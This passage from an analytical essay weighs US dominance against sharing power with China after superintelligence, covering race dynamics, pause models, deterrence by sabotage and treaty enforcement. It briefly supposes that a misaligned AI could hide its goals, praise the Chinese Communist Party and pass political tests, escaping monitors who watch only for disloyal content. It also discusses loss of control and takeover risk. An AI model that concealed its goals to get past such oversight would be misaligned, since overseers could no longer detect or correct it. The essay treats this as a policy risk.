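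Being equally pessimistic about everyone does not change r. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential, and he now thinks it would achieve 5 to 10 percent. Someone who agreed with him might divide all three values by ten, but the ratio between sharing and dominance would stay at 0.875.

The shares are far from proportional to population. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity but would get more than eight times that share. China, with about 17 percent, would get slightly more than its proportional share, and everyone else would get a little over half of theirs. The split looks less generous to Americans when compared with what the US has now. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025.

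Dividing everything by population instead would give an r of about 0.85. The total hardly changes because, in this example, most of what the US gave up would go to countries whose rule is worth almost as much as US rule. The two divisions are very different in fairness, though.

The final division of space need not follow the same percentages as the division of computing power and robots. *AI 2040* has a separate scheme for space, which would give people around the world claims they could sell. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. The critic of the epilogue compares the tradable claims to the vouchers that Russians received for state companies in the 1990s. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that this would happen with space,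 because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If the critic is right, the eventual shares would depend more on who was rich when trading began than on any treaty between governments.

### Diminishing value in the example

Diminishing value can raise r a little or a great deal, depending on what it is that diminishes.

Suppose that each additional good thing matters less the more the world already has, whoever produces it. Taking the square root of each total raises r from 0.875 to 0.94, because the good lost by sharing would have mattered least. Sharing still has less value, because a smaller total has a smaller square root.

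Each society might produce its own kind of good, with separate diminishing returns for each kind. For example, the world might gain a lot from having some Confucian civilisation and some American civilisation, but not much from a second billion galaxies of either. In that case, we apply the square root to each share separately and then add the results. The American part is worth 0.30, the Chinese part 0.13 and the others' part 0.30, for a total of 0.73, which is nearly one and a half times the value of US dominance.

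However, the second result depends on the three societies differing from one another and each being uniform internally. It supports sharing with the Chinese government only if a dominant US would not allow the same variety by itself.

Similar reasoning applies to moral uncertainty. Some moral views need only modest resources. On one such view, for example, the future is nearly perfect once a few hundred galaxies contain flourishing human societies. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving such views a small share because it would take so little from everyone else. A dominant US that thought only one view worth satisfying would miss this gain.

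### Gains from moral trade

Two parties with different values can often do better than dividing everything in proportion. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example, most people want an ideal society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they hoped for without having to change their minds.

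Such trades depend on the parties wanting different things. One might care about resources near home, while another doesn't mind where they are. One might want benefits soon, while another is willing to wait. Trades can also produce what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise, and each group would value the result almost as highly as if it had controlled everything.

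In the running example, sharing falls short of US dominance by 0.0625, so trade would have to raise sharing's total by a seventh to close the gap. That seems small compared with the gains from trade in the Milky Way example, but only trades that would not happen under US dominance count. A dominant America would contain environmentalists, Christians and utilitarians who could bargain with one another, so the advantage of sharing is whatever Chinese and other governments could add.

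The gains from trade are also smallest when both parties have linear views, which is where the stakes are largest. Each party wants every galaxy for its own purpose, so swapping one galaxy for another helps neither. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that similar values can make this worse. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

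Another difficulty is making sure that people keep their word. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is less hopeful about contracts between galaxies. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his computers with pure pleasure if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Earl cannot easily tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing, and news of any cheating would take about two million years to reach him. Large trades would therefore have to happen early, while everyone was still close together, or rely on a trusted enforcer at both ends.

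### Would everyone come to agree?

Sharing would not make the future any worse if all the parties eventually settled on the same values and acted on them, since it would not matter who owned which galaxy. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship would do no harm in the long run, because the dictator would work out what was good and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

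MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect people to converge on the same values. People everywhere now want health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for many other ends. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will disagree about those ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they could be anywhere. ASI would let people take moral reflection much further, so their values could end up much further apart.

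Better advice might not bring them back into agreement either, because people choose their advisers. Politicians usually hire advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Even two people who both became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to do with every galaxy they owned.

Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. China might change in the same way if it were surrounded by richer and freer neighbours. But pressure moves people towards the values of the strongest party, whether or not those values are right.

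Partial agreement would still help. If reflection closed half the gap between American rule and everyone else's, r would rise from 0.875 to 0.94.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why its delegates don't have ASI solve moral philosophy before they negotiate the space treaty. One of the authors replied that handing such problems to AI was basically the right move, but that building an AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult. Waiting would also require governments to promise to accept the answer before they knew whom it favoured. A party that expected to lose by it would have good reason to negotiate the treaty first.

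### Threats, waste and cruelty

When parties with different values can bargain, they can also blackmail each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture billions of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. The more he cares about suffering, the easier he is to exploit, so resources could gradually pass from kind people to ruthless ones even if nobody carried out a threat.

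Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. Suppose that 1 percent of all resources went into executed threats, and that each unit spent this way did ten times as much harm as it would do good in the ideal society. That would subtract 0.1 from the value of the shared future and reduce r from 0.875 to 0.675. Nobody knows whether 1 percent is a sensible figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that little has been published on threats, partly because spreading knowledge of the subject might encourage them, and that they have not studied it closely themselves.

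Arrangements for keeping the peace could create new threats. Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* describes a scenario in which China decides that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by deliberately triggering this mutual destruction, or by threatening to.

Competition for unclaimed space could waste resources even if nobody is malicious. If anyone may keep whatever they reach first, everyone has a reason to burn more fuel on faster probes, and the race might consume whole stars. Forethought calls this "burning the cosmic commons" and says the size of the loss is very unclear. If a tenth of all resources were lost, r would be about 0.79. A treaty that settled the boundaries before anyone left the solar system would prevent most of the loss, and US dominance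 would prevent all of it if the US could stop its own citizens and companies from racing.

Atrocities within another party's borders are harder to deal with. If stars are easier to defend than to attack, a government could torture digital minds on an enormous scale and its neighbours would be unable to stop it. Anyone who has already lowered the value of Chinese rule because of this possibility would count it twice by also subtracting it as a loss from conflict. But the risk also grows with the number of independent governments. Even if each is very unlikely to turn cruel, at least one probably will if billions of star systems govern themselves.

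*AI 2040*'s rules for space therefore forbid slavery and torture everywhere. Forethought goes further and proposes putting an incorruptible ASI, or nightwatchman, on every probe, with the power to stop mass suffering, theft of other people's resources and experiments that might destroy the universe. The nightwatchman could also enforce Earl's contract with Andy. But Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only those few rules. The scheme could create a new tyrant, and a bug shared by every copy would put all the colonies at risk together.

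### If the best futures are rare

The most serious objection to compromise is that a nearly ideal future is hard to achieve. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that there is "no easy eutopia", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value. One reason is that value may be a product of several factors. Suppose a civilisation's value is its scores on five factors multiplied together, including which minds it creates and how it treats them. A reasonable-sounding compromise that scored 70 percent on each would achieve only 17 percent of the possible value.

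This is mainly a problem for joint rule, in which two governments must compromise on everything. If they divide space instead, the American part can still be superb, but the other parts may aim at something else. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists, and thought the loss of value there would be enormous even if rules against slavery and torture held. Another reader replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas, and that tolerance had worked better than wars of religion. That is a good reason to prefer tolerance to endless conflict, but it doesn't show that tolerance is better than secure rule by whoever has the right values.

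A better reply is that people who aim at a narrow target may be able to reach it through trade. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Those aiming at the target need not control many resources at first if they can buy the rest from people who want something different. How much they could buy depends on who else wants those resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those whose desire for more resources never diminishes. If the right view is linear, the other ninety-nine will demand a lot in exchange for their resources.

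The objection also applies to US dominance, because Americans might fail to find the best kind of future. Suppose that the US has a 10 percent chance of finding it, China 2 percent and the other countries, treated as a single party, 8 percent, and that any other future is worth almost nothing. US dominance is then worth 0.1. With shares of 35, 20 and 45 percent and no contact between the parties, sharing is worth 0.075, so r is 0.75. But if the three search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 percent, nearly twice the US chance alone.

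Sharing would therefore be much better than dominance if a discovery spread to everyone, and worse if it stayed where it was made. On these figures, the two are equally good if the discoverers can persuade or pay the others to use about 22 percent of their resources in the new way. That might be easy if Beijing mostly wanted territory near Earth and would let others decide how to use distant galaxies. It would be nearly impossible if the treaty let each government ban foreign ideas from its part of space and barred governments from selling galaxies.

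## How the choice of goal changes the risks on the way

All of these values assume that humans are still in control when the division takes place. Whether they are depends partly on what governments aim for beforehand. A government that wants dominance must reach ASI well ahead of its rivals, while one willing to share can reach it at the same time, which leaves it freer to go slowly and let others observe its work.

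Speed matters because powerful AI is easier to build than powerful AI that is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and discourage American and Chinese researchers from helping each other. A race would also change how much danger leaders accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

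A race also gives the country that is behind a reason to attack while it still can. In the early 1960s the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. A Chinese leader who expected American ASI to end his country's independence might likewise consider attacking before the US built it.

Finally, a government that wants to win has to hide what it is doing. Fewer people can then notice safety problems, and a coup at home becomes easier.

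Aiming to share would weaken these pressures but not remove them. American companies can race one another even without Chinese competition, and two governments that had agreed to share might still suspect each other of cheating.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the assumptions behind a race to AGI are also reasons not to race.

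They find two assumptions in the case for racing. One is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states understand this and act rationally, with survival as their highest priority. Without such an advantage, a state could tolerate coming second, and if China didn't understand what ASI could do, it would have no motive to race.

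If both assumptions are true and the US starts a crash programme, China would see a project that could make its nuclear weapons useless. It might steal the results, which would erase the American lead. If it couldn't steal them, it might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think the US could escape this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what ASI meant, but then there would be no race. The US might keep the project secret, but the enormous buildings and amounts of electricity it needed would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

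Even if the US avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built, and an AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat the US military too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in AI ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene before it went too far. Control would also be hardest during a sudden jump, since safety methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable one a few weeks later.

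Even if the US kept control, the few people in charge of the AI might stage a coup and destroy the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will.

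They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a country would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

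So winning without opposition has to be worse for a country than mutual restraint. Showing that racing is dangerous, or that both sides would prefer that neither raced, isn't enough, since that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The condition is plausible for a country that only wants to be safe, because it has little to gain from ASI if nobody else is building it. It is less plausible for a country that wants dominance for its own sake, or wants the cures and wealth ASI could bring, because that country would see an opportunity if its rival hadn't noticed ASI.

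Even a country that only wants to survive might race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US is about to build ASI and expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI anyway, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country with this goal would build.

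The example shows that their conclusion depends on the size of the risks. A country that cares only about survival should hold back when the danger of building is greater than the chance that its rival will build anyway. If the risks of war and of a coup raised the danger of building from 10 to 30 percent, holding back would be better. Good inspections could have the same effect by reducing the chance that the rival builds anyway from 20 to 5 percent. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections needn't be perfect, but how good they must be depends on how dangerous the race is, and the two decline to estimate the chance of losing control.

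The comparison also depends on how bad Chinese success would be. If the whole 20 percent were Chinese dominance, and the US considered this half as bad as extinction, the two choices would be equally good.

Some people reject the assumptions themselves. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on the idea that the winner would take everything, because Chinese models are so close behind and programmers' favourite model changed nearly every month in 2025. That is good evidence about today's market but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did its own research. Rendall and his co-authors question whether China is racing towards ASI at all. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and report that most talk of a race comes from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. If they are right, an American bid for dominance could start a race with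 China.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that doesn't attack is usually safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of trying. Suppose that D is 100 and I is negligible. If the strike has a 50 percent chance of working, the prize must be worth at least 100. If it has a 10 percent chance, the prize must be worth at least 900. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive.

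An AI race has no such safeguard. Nobody could retaliate against a country that already had ASI under its control, and if a country lost control of its ASI, countries that had held back from building it would suffer too. A government might reason that it should take the gamble of building ASI itself, since it would be exposed to the danger either way.

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his co-authors, a former head of Google and an AI entrepreneur, think a threat could still work if made earlier. ASI would require huge data centres, which are easy to see and hard to protect. A country that sought a monopoly should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished, starting with covert interference and using military strikes only if that failed. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and believe it already describes the position of the US and China.

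This arrangement needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain it deliberately. They say each side should make clear what would provoke a response, build its data centres far from cities, and let the other check that AI services described as ordinary really are. They reject a voluntary moratorium because neither side could verify it, so each would continue in secret. They expect the standoff to delay ASI, but not to prevent it forever.

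If they are right, the US has no realistic path to dominance, and the choice is between sharing power by agreement and sharing it under threat. But there are good reasons to doubt that the threat would keep working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would also struggle to agree on when a project had gone too far, because nobody can count AI abilities the way inspectors count missiles.

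Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would go to war to stop the other's AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not destroy the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The same reasons that make a preventive war less likely also make the threat of sabotage less credible. Someone who opposes racing because China would attack, and opposes relying on deterrence because China wouldn't, is making two conflicting forecasts.

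War could still come indirectly. Rendall et al. point out that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion might frighten a rival just as much. A race would make any crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories harder to settle. Faster military AI would also give leaders less time to think, and hidden cyberattacks could leave both sides believing they would win.

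### When would a country choose to pause?

Katzke and Futerman assume that holding back is better than winning alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to work out when that would be true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its ASI, whereas a country that wins after pausing is certain to keep control.

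Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1 the winner takes everything, and when W is 0.5 the loser ends up half as well off as the winner. Loss of control costs both countries C. A joint pause is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it, which requires that for each of them

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

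L is the chance that the country would lose if both paused, s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and B measures how much racing helps. In the paper's main case, B is 1.5, so racing against an equal rival that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The condition then simplifies to C ≥ 5.18 × W × L − 1. The table applies it to four cases.

| Chance that the leader wins if both pause | What the loser gets | C needed for a stable joint pause |
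|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 1.6 |
| 50% | Half as much as the winner | 0.3 |
| 80% | Nothing | 3.1 |
| 80% | Half as much as the winner | 1.1 |

So the main condition is that losing control is bad enough compared with losing the race. In a winner-takes-all contest between equal rivals, both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if the other does, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

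A leader who thought death better than communist rule would consider loss of control no worse than defeat, so C would be 0. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US has the same attitude. In this model, such a country would break a joint pause unless it had more than about an 80 percent chance of winning anyway. Whether self-interest favours a moratorium therefore depends on whether leaders consider loss of control worse than losing to a rival.

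The table also shows that sharing can make a pause easier to reach. Equal rivals need a C of 1.6 to agree to a pause, but only 0.3 if the loser is promised half as much as the winner, because coming second is then less bad. A large lead makes a pause harder to reach, since the country behind has less to lose by breaking it. If the US has an 80 percent chance of winning, it would agree to a joint pause at almost any C above zero, but China would agree only above 3.1. Offering China a good outcome even if it loses would lower that to 1.1.

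In the model, however, one country still wins after a joint pause, and if W is 1 it still takes everything. The pause makes the contest safe, but it doesn't create a shared future. The model also assumes that each country chooses once, that pausing removes all the danger, and that the loser never builds its own ASI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a longer contest might change the results, because a country could pause for a while and then sprint.

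They argue that leaders are becoming more worried about losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence comes from the US and its allies, so it is little help in estimating C for the few people in Beijing who would decide. In September 2026, President Trump was still proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Could a large American lead make things safer?

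Delaney tentatively thinks the risk from misaligned ASI is lower if the US leads than if China does. If the US were far ahead, it could slow down at the crucial moment and spend the time on safety. If China took the lead, it would probably be by a small margin, and both countries would race recklessly. He also believes that fewer people in China understand the danger of misaligned ASI. He grants that Beijing might centralise its AI projects, which would stop Chinese companies from racing one another, but he expects this to help only a little.

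Delaney is less sure about war, and calls the overall effect of a lead on the risk of war "murky". A country that was far behind might accept that it couldn't win a fight, but it might also be desperate, or too proud to accept a lopsided settlement. A leader who expects to become overwhelmingly powerful also has trouble making believable promises, because nobody could hold him to them later.

Safety measures might use up very little of the US lead over China. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) estimated their cost. The main American bills at the time would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a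 leading model. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the total to about 1 percent. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent.

Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he thought gave the US a lead of one or two years. An extra 2 percent in costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one and shorten the lead by less than a week. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce it far more. According to projections he cited, the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the US allowed sales.

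Safety rules might even lengthen the US lead, because the security that keeps an AI from escaping also keeps spies out. This is a strong argument against the claim that modest regulation would endanger that lead. But it hardly applies to a slowdown as long as Plan A's, because China would overtake the US if the US slowed down that long alone.

The harder question is whether the US would use its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected it to "cash in" part of the lead if necessary. Rendall and his co-authors object that he assumed the government would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether ASI would be aligned. They also think he assumed that China would not attack before the US finished or resist the rules the US imposed afterwards.

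A lead gives a government extra time, which it could waste. The lead would do the most good if the US announced in advance how it would use that time and offered China enough to make waiting worthwhile.

### Would the Chinese Communist Party pull the plug sooner?

A shared future would leave China with its own advanced AI, so its ability to notice and stop a dangerous system would matter to everyone. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, offered some hope in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Ding Xuexiang, one of seven members of the party's top committee, had said at Davos that China should not go all out on AI before it knew where the brakes were. Shih said the party feared that someone inside or outside China would use AI to take its power. He expected it to place people in every agency and company that used advanced AI, ready to stop it. He was "all but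 certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already pull the plug.

The Chinese Communist Party's obsession with control is its worst trait, but it might help protect the world from AI. The party should fear a machine it can't control, and it might be less hesitant than Washington to shut down a private company.

But when Patel asked what would make these people act, Shih gave the example of an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned AI that was hiding its goals would not produce such material. It would probably praise the party and pass every political test, so people watching for disloyal content could miss it completely.

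Officials might also hide bad news. The Soviet authorities at first concealed the Chernobyl disaster, and police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues at the end of 2019 about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese company who found something alarming would have to report it privately to superiors who might suffer for passing it on. US companies also have reasons to keep quiet, but outsiders have more ways to find out. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published its own investigation.

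China's system is probably better at stopping an AI once its leaders are alarmed, but worse at alerting them in time. Early warning matters more with a deceptive ASI, because a late order to shut it down might fail. Shih's account is better evidence about diplomacy, since leaders who fear losing control to a machine have a selfish reason to accept a verified slowdown, whatever they think of American values. But Patel noted that Xi responded to DeepSeek's success by urging companies to move faster.

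### Counting a risk twice

In the running example, US dominance is worth 0.5 if no misaligned takeover occurs. The chance of a takeover should be counted separately. Suppose that pursuing dominance carries a 20 percent chance of takeover, that a takeover is worth nothing, and that dominance otherwise succeeds. The plan is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who lowers the value of dominance to 0.4 because the race is dangerous, and then multiplies by 0.8, counts the risk twice and gets 0.32.

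The danger of a coup is easier to count twice. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to winning. If the US has a 90 percent chance of avoiding war, an 80 percent chance of then keeping control of its AI, and a 60 percent chance of then staying free, its chance of clearing all three barriers is 43 percent. But the 0.5 already allows for the possibility that the US does not stay free, so multiplying it by 43 percent, which gives 0.22, would count that danger twice. Multiplying it by the 72 percent chance of clearing the first two barriers gives 0.36.

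If a secret race made a coup more likely, the value of US dominance should fall instead. For someone who cares about both comfort and moral progress, it would fall from 0.69 to 0.57 if America's chance of staying free dropped from 60 to 40 percent and the chance of stagnation rose by the same 20 points.

Supporters of dominance can make the same mistake about sharing if they count a pre-ASI war over Taiwan as part of the loss from conflict. In the formula for a shared future, that loss covers threats and fighting after the division. An earlier war should be counted in the probabilities, and it could happen under either plan.

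## Would a shared future stay shared?

A treaty might get both countries safely to ASI and still fail afterwards, because the stronger one could then take everything. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One party has good reason to make a promise now but little reason to keep it later, and the other party knows this.

Both countries have broken promises of this kind. In 1868 the US guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1984 China promised that Hong Kong could keep its own system for 50 years after 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law on the city. The Lakota and the people of Hong Kong had the promises in writing but no means of enforcing them.

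### A promise in two periods

Suppose that in the first period, before ASI, the US and China agree that the US will get 80 percent of the resources in space and China 20 percent. In the second period, the US turns out to have the stronger ASI. It can keep its promise and get 80 percent, or attack China and try to take everything. An attack has some chance, p, of starting a war that leaves the US with nothing.

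If American leaders value resources linearly, attacking is worth 1 − p and keeping the promise is worth 0.8, so they will keep it only if p is at least 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to a share of any size, so China can count on a tenth of the resources if p is at least 10 percent, and on half if p is at least 50 percent. If the leaders have square-root preferences, a p of about 11 percent is enough to deter them from taking China's fifth of the universe, because it would add little to what they already have.

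Before ASI, China's nuclear weapons keep p high. If American ASI produced near-perfect missile defences, p might fall to 2 percent, and fear of war could then protect a share of at most 2 percent from a linear-minded rival.

Chinese leaders can work this out before they sign. If they have square-root preferences and a 20 percent chance of winning a race, they should sign as long as they see at least a 45 percent chance that the US will keep its word, even if they would get nothing were the US to break it. Leaders with linear preferences would need to be certain that the US will keep its word. Doubts about the second period can therefore prevent a deal that both countries want in the first period. Americans have the same worry, since China might pull ahead instead.

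Other things could restrain the winner. Its courts or voters might insist on honouring the treaty, its leaders might be honest, or its own AI might refuse to attack. But the weaker country can rely on these restraints only if they would survive the arrival of ASI.

### A deal first, or victory first

In Plan A, the two countries strike their deal while nobody knows who would win. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner prefers to wait until it is clear that the US will win. The US would then offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share ASI's peaceful benefits, and China would accept American safety rules in return. He thinks that China would agree because it would have no better option, and that the offer would make a last-ditch attack on American projects less likely.

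Aschenbrenner expects any earlier deal to collapse because cheating would bring too great an advantage. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so either side would have gained little by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had disarmed completely, the same few hundred would have given the cheater a monopoly. He thinks an agreement to hold back from ASI would be as fragile as complete disarmament, because a lead of a few months could be decisive.

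In his 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that anyone who cheated on a deal would have too few chips to succeed. If a hidden project with a tiny fraction of the world's computing power could reach ASI in two years, then without a deal the open projects could reach it in a few months, which would be even more dangerous. That is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would last.

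Under Aschenbrenner's timing, China bears most of the risk of betrayal. By the time the US makes its offer, China may have no way to punish it for breaking the deal. If Chinese leaders expect this, they have a reason to sabotage American projects before the offer is made, and preventing sabotage is the purpose of the offer. The US, meanwhile, has to survive the race, which risks war and loss of control of AI.

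His offer is more believable than a promise of galaxies, because the US would gain almost nothing by going back on it. Leaving China alone within its present borders would mean giving up only a minute amount compared with the resources in space. But an offer that gives China so little would not create a shared future, since China would keep its territory on Earth while the US decided what happened everywhere else.

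An early deal moves more of the risk to the US. Kokotajlo says the US would keep its lead in computing power but give up its lead in algorithms, because all research would be public. If the deal then failed, China would be a stronger competitor than before. China's risk is that the US, which would still have more chips, would break the deal first, after China had let inspectors into its most sensitive sites.

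There may be a period between these two timings when the US is clearly ahead but China can still do serious damage. The US could then back a promise with something China would keep, such as control over part of the American chip supply. But if a lead of months is decisive, that period could pass before diplomats agree on an agenda.

### How *AI 2040* would hold the deal together

*AI 2040* assumes that the two governments don't trust each other, and it starts with inspection. According to Hamamoto, within a year every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power has to account for its chips, and each government becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly higher figure for hidden chips, 1.5 percent, and reports the *AI 2040* team's estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to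 gain a decisive advantage. The deal would have to achieve its purpose within that time.

Inspection works only if governments know what they own. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left even the Chinese government unsure where many of China's chips are. China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it has no secret data centre.

Plan A would make research public to catch cheating at the declared sites. Companies would publish logs of their research as it happened, so that rival companies, foreign governments and academics could look for problems. An auditor who visited only once a month would leave a company free to misbehave between visits, and might not recognise a dangerous experiment presented as safety research.

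The last device is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. In case somebody found a way around the codes, the US would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or destroy the other's machines without bombing its cities. That would leave the world with roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

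Kokotajlo thinks the deal would become more stable each year, because both economies would depend more on the new data centres and so have more to lose. He also compares it to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when two hostile governments worked together every day against a common enemy. But that alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat. The common enemy in this deal would be misaligned AI, and once researchers knew how to align ASI, each country would lose its strongest reason to cooperate just when it had the most to gain from breaking the deal.

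### A 48 percent chance of failure

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

The 48 percent figure covers impaired agreements as well as collapsed ones. An agreement would have collapsed if China had withdrawn completely, but it might count as impaired and still prevent a race if China kept inspectors out of a few military sites. The chance of complete collapse should therefore be lower than 48 percent. A failed agreement also need not end in catastrophe. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan A at between 19 and 30 percent, so they must expect many failed agreements to end without a takeover.

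Even an agreement that held would not necessarily be safe. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to go wrong is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be harmless. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second.

In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029 and ASI arrives in 2040, so ten years would cover most of the time before ASI and none after it. A 48 percent chance of failure over ten years works out to about 6 percent a year. If that rate never changed, about 4 percent of such deals would last 50 years, and practically none would last long enough to divide up distant galaxies. For sharing to be permanent, the yearly risk would have to fall almost to zero after ASI.

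### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Tom Davidson mainly worries that neither government would carry out the threat. His *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

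If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but the US would then destroy China's. Retaliation would fall on the country trying to enforce the treaty, whereas in a nuclear standoff it falls on the attacker. The enforcing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s this would mean wrecking most of both economies.

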